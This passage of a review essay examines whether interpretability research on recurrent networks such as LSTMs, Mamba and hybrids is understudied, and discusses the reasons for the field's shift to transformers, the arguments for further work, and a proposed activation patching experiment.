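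Their review also lists 11 milestones from 2020 to 2023. Eight involve a transformer. Only one involves a recurrent network, a pair of LSTMs that read a text in opposite directions, and that study also covered a transformer. The list reflects two authors' judgement and starts after most of the LSTM work, so it is better evidence of which networks got attention from 2020 onwards than of how much attention recurrent networks have received overall.

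Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, selected papers by criteria that favour transformers. They included related architectures only when relevant to the methods, and excluded "unrelated neural architectures". They recorded which architecture each paper addressed, but a count from their sample would largely reflect these criteria. Reviews like this may also prolong the imbalance, because newcomers who learn the field from them will read little about recurrent networks.

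A rough count of the visual tools for recurrent networks should be possible. La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) collected 196 papers for *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, kept 67 and classified each on 38 properties, including the type of model. They put the full classification online. However, they included only interactive tools, which rules out static pictures such as the coloured text of 2015, probably the best-known visualisation of a hidden state.

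The claim that the area is understudied therefore rests on researchers' judgement. Several groups who know the literature well agree that transformers receive most of the research attention, and there is little reason to doubt them. But none of them gives a figure for how large the gap is or how it has changed since state-space models appeared.

### How much work exists

Despite the gap, there is earlier work on recurrent networks. Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the years when work with probes flourished, on properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Transformers were new at the time, so many of the networks studied were LSTMs. LSTMVis, RNNVis and the ablations that found the grammatical number units date from the same years.

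Some of the work is easy to overlook because it isn't about language. LSTMs are often used for time series, and in their survey La Rosa and colleagues list nine visual tools that show which parts of a time series influenced a prediction. Five of the nine are meant for people with little or no knowledge of deep learning, and the researchers note that health care is well represented among them. Most such tools for text are meant for people who build or train networks.

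Computational neuroscience is another large source of this research. Researchers there train recurrent networks on tasks like those that animals perform in experiments, then compare the networks' activity with brain recordings. Sussillo and Barak's fixed-point method comes from this field, and the sentiment studies that found line attractors used it. A search limited to papers on language models would miss most of this work, even though its methods analyse hidden states directly.

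Work on state-space models has also grown since 2024. For example, *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) compares architectures on artificial tasks that require a model to retrieve something from earlier in its input. The aim is to find the mechanism behind each architecture's successes and failures, because models with similar scores may reach them in different ways.

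But much of the recent work on Mamba examines only the residual stream, including the feature comparison by Nagaraj and colleagues and the lenses and probes that Paulo and colleagues tested. The best case for calling the area understudied is therefore narrow. Researchers know a fair amount about small LSTMs and networks trained on simple tasks, but much less about what information the states of full-sized recurrent language models contain, and less still about which of that information the models use.

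### Why attention went elsewhere

Several well-documented changes could explain the neglect, but their role in it is an inference, because there seems to be no survey of why interpretability researchers chose the architectures they study.

The most convincing explanation is that language modelling moved to transformers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that a large proportion of mechanistic interpretability researchers turned to transformers, and Barez and colleagues write that transformers increased both the need and the opportunity for interpretability research. The need grew because these models were powerful and widely used, and the opportunity came from attention, which gives every pair of tokens a weight that a researcher can plot. An LSTM has no equivalent, since its gates show how much of a memory it keeps but not which earlier word the memory came from.

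Concern about safety probably strengthened the shift. Barez and colleagues say that AI safety motivates many studies in the field, and people who want to make deployed systems safer have good reason to study the kind of model that companies deploy. On this view, neglecting LSTMs after 2017 was sensible given what people were using, and it became a problem only when recurrent layers returned to large language models.

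Software also shifted towards transformers. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, a free software library, as a key tool of the field. Ordinary machine-learning software is built for training, whereas TransformerLens lets researchers save, remove or replace the internal activations of models such as GPT-2 while they run. Tests that once required custom code now take a few lines. This probably drew people towards the models the library supports, though no source measures the effect.

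Another practical obstacle with Mamba is that the usual fast code computes the states for a whole text inside a single operation on the graphics processor and does not save them. A researcher can obtain every state by running the model one token at a time, but this is slower and produces a lot of data. At two bytes per number, the states of the 2.8-billion-parameter model take up about 10.5 megabytes per token, or 10.5 gigabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens. The residual stream at all 64 layers takes up about a third of a gigabyte for the same text, which may be one reason so many studies use it instead.

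However, missing tools can't fully explain why the area is understudied, because they make a study harder but not impossible. The states of an LSTM are small and easy to record, and researchers wrote their own programs for this long before TransformerLens. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* used an existing library, pyvene, with open-source versions of the models and only minor modifications.

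Another proposed reason is that effects are hard to trace through many repeated updates. Barez and colleagues list this among the open questions, but its influence on what people choose to study is undocumented. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a circuit, the usual object of study in mechanistic interpretability, as a part of the network that forms a graph without loops. A recurrent network contains a loop, so a researcher has to unroll it into a separate copy for every time step to fit the definition.

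The unrolled network can be very deep because its depth grows with the length of the text, whereas a transformer's longest chain of computations depends only on its number of layers. In the LSTM that tracked a 230-character quotation, a change at the opening quotation mark passes through about 230 updates before reaching the closing mark. Even in ARC's network, which has only 16 units, a change in one unit after the first number could reach a given unit after the tenth by up to $16^8$ routes, or about 4.3 billion.

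This difficulty varies with the type of network. Within a Mamba layer, a change in one coordinate of the state stays in that coordinate, so it is easy to follow. But the change also affects the layer's output, and through it the states of all the layers above, where it is hard to trace.

The distributed nature of hidden states is a weaker explanation, because transformers share this difficulty and have received much more attention. In both architectures, many units carry no readable meaning on their own. Sawant and Krejčí describe superposition, where single neurons respond to several unrelated things, as a core problem in transformers. Researchers kept studying transformers anyway and developed sparse autoencoders to deal with it.

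The weakness of the early evidence is a similar case. Barez and colleagues call the studies of 2015 and 2016 "largely manual", because researchers inspected individual neurons and reported what they saw. Few of those studies included a causal test, which might have made the subject look like a collection of curiosities. The first pictures of attention in transformers had the same shortage of causal tests, but in 2019 researchers began to argue about whether attention weights explain a model's output at all, and this led to more research. The agreement studies also supplied causal tests for LSTMs that year, but the field was already moving away from LSTMs.

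ARC offers a different explanation, based more on model size than architecture. It says that, in its opinion, the ambitious part of the field has "historically underinvested" in fully understanding slightly complex models, and has instead tried to partly understand extremely complex ones. It suspects that one reason is confusion about what a full explanation would be. If ARC is right, recurrent networks have been neglected indirectly, because many of the small networks that would make good test cases are recurrent. But the criticism applies equally to small transformers, and ARC's own collection contains both kinds of network.

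### Is more research worth the effort?

The main argument for more work is that recurrent layers are back in use. Paulo and colleagues note that recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV have matched or exceeded transformers of equal size on standard measures, which suggests that future systems may use new architectures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes a similar point about frontier models in general. Neither paper shows that purely recurrent models will replace transformers, but the argument holds even if they don't, because hybrids such as Nemotron already combine recurrent and transformer layers.

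In a hybrid, a fact from early in the text can reach the answer through attention, through a recurrent state or through both. Researchers who examine only the attention layers could conclude that the model has lost a fact its recurrent states still carry. The two routes are also hard to separate. In hybrids whose attention covers only recent tokens, researchers can place the fact so far back that it can't reach the answer by attention alone. Where attention covers the whole text, they have to intervene on one route and leave the other intact.

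A second argument concerns models that might reason in hidden vectors instead of text. When a language model writes out its reasoning, people can read the words, even if they are an imperfect guide to the computation. If the model instead passed a vector from one step to the next and wrote nothing, that vector would be a hidden state, and people could follow the reasoning only by reading it. The Sokoban network is a small working example, although its board-shaped state made its plans unusually easy to display. The strength of this argument depends on whether developers build large models that reason this way.

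More work on recurrent models could also help researchers understand transformers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that research on a single family of models can't distinguish general findings from those specific to that family. If researchers found a direction for sentiment in ten transformers, it could reflect something about language or something about transformers. Finding it in a recurrent model trained on the same text would favour the first explanation. Nagaraj and colleagues attempted such a comparison, and the problems with their cut-off show that these comparisons need better controls.

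ARC argues that fully understanding its small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, because the large models can easily do the same tasks. Even if a language model finds the second-largest number in a completely different way, the small networks are still a useful test of methods, since a method that can't explain 432 parameters is unlikely to explain billions. Barez and colleagues report an objection to the goal of complete understanding, which is that it may be impractical and that partial understanding combined with good safeguards may be enough for most uses. Anyone who accepts this has less reason to study ARC's small networks, but may still want to know what the state of a deployed hybrid contains.

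The opposing case starts from the results of Paulo and colleagues. If most of the methods they tried on recurrent models already work, a separate research programme might add little, and researchers could apply each new transformer method to Mamba as it appears. Barez and colleagues report that others have also adapted knowledge editing and circuit evaluation, with varying success.

This argument is strongest for the residual stream, which Mamba shares with transformers, and much weaker for the recurrent state. Wang and Reid had to adapt their lens to read the state, and their removal experiment on Mamba-2 shows that a borrowed method can give readable results without revealing what the model depends on. Paulo and colleagues themselves found that some methods worked better when they used the state, which is a reason to develop methods specifically for it.

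A better objection is that studying recurrent models means neglecting other subjects. Barez and colleagues say that anyone planning a large investment in mechanistic interpretability should first estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the money. Within the field, researchers could instead study the mixture-of-experts layers in many current transformers. These layers contain from 8 to more than 256 small networks and use a few of them for each token. Changing an activation in one such layer can alter which small networks later layers use, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in the output. Transformers with these layers are already widely used, so a researcher who wants to help with deployed systems could reasonably start with them.

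The choice depends largely on how much hybrids rely on their recurrent states, which researchers could measure with activation patching, a standard method for transformers. They would run a hybrid on two prompts that differ in one early fact, copy the recurrent states from the first run into the second at a later token, and check whether the answer changes to match the first prompt. Copying the stored attention data instead would test how much the answer depends on attention. If copying the recurrent states rarely changed the answer, existing transformer methods would cover most of what matters in these models. If it often did, much of the model's memory would be in the recurrent states, which researchers have examined least.
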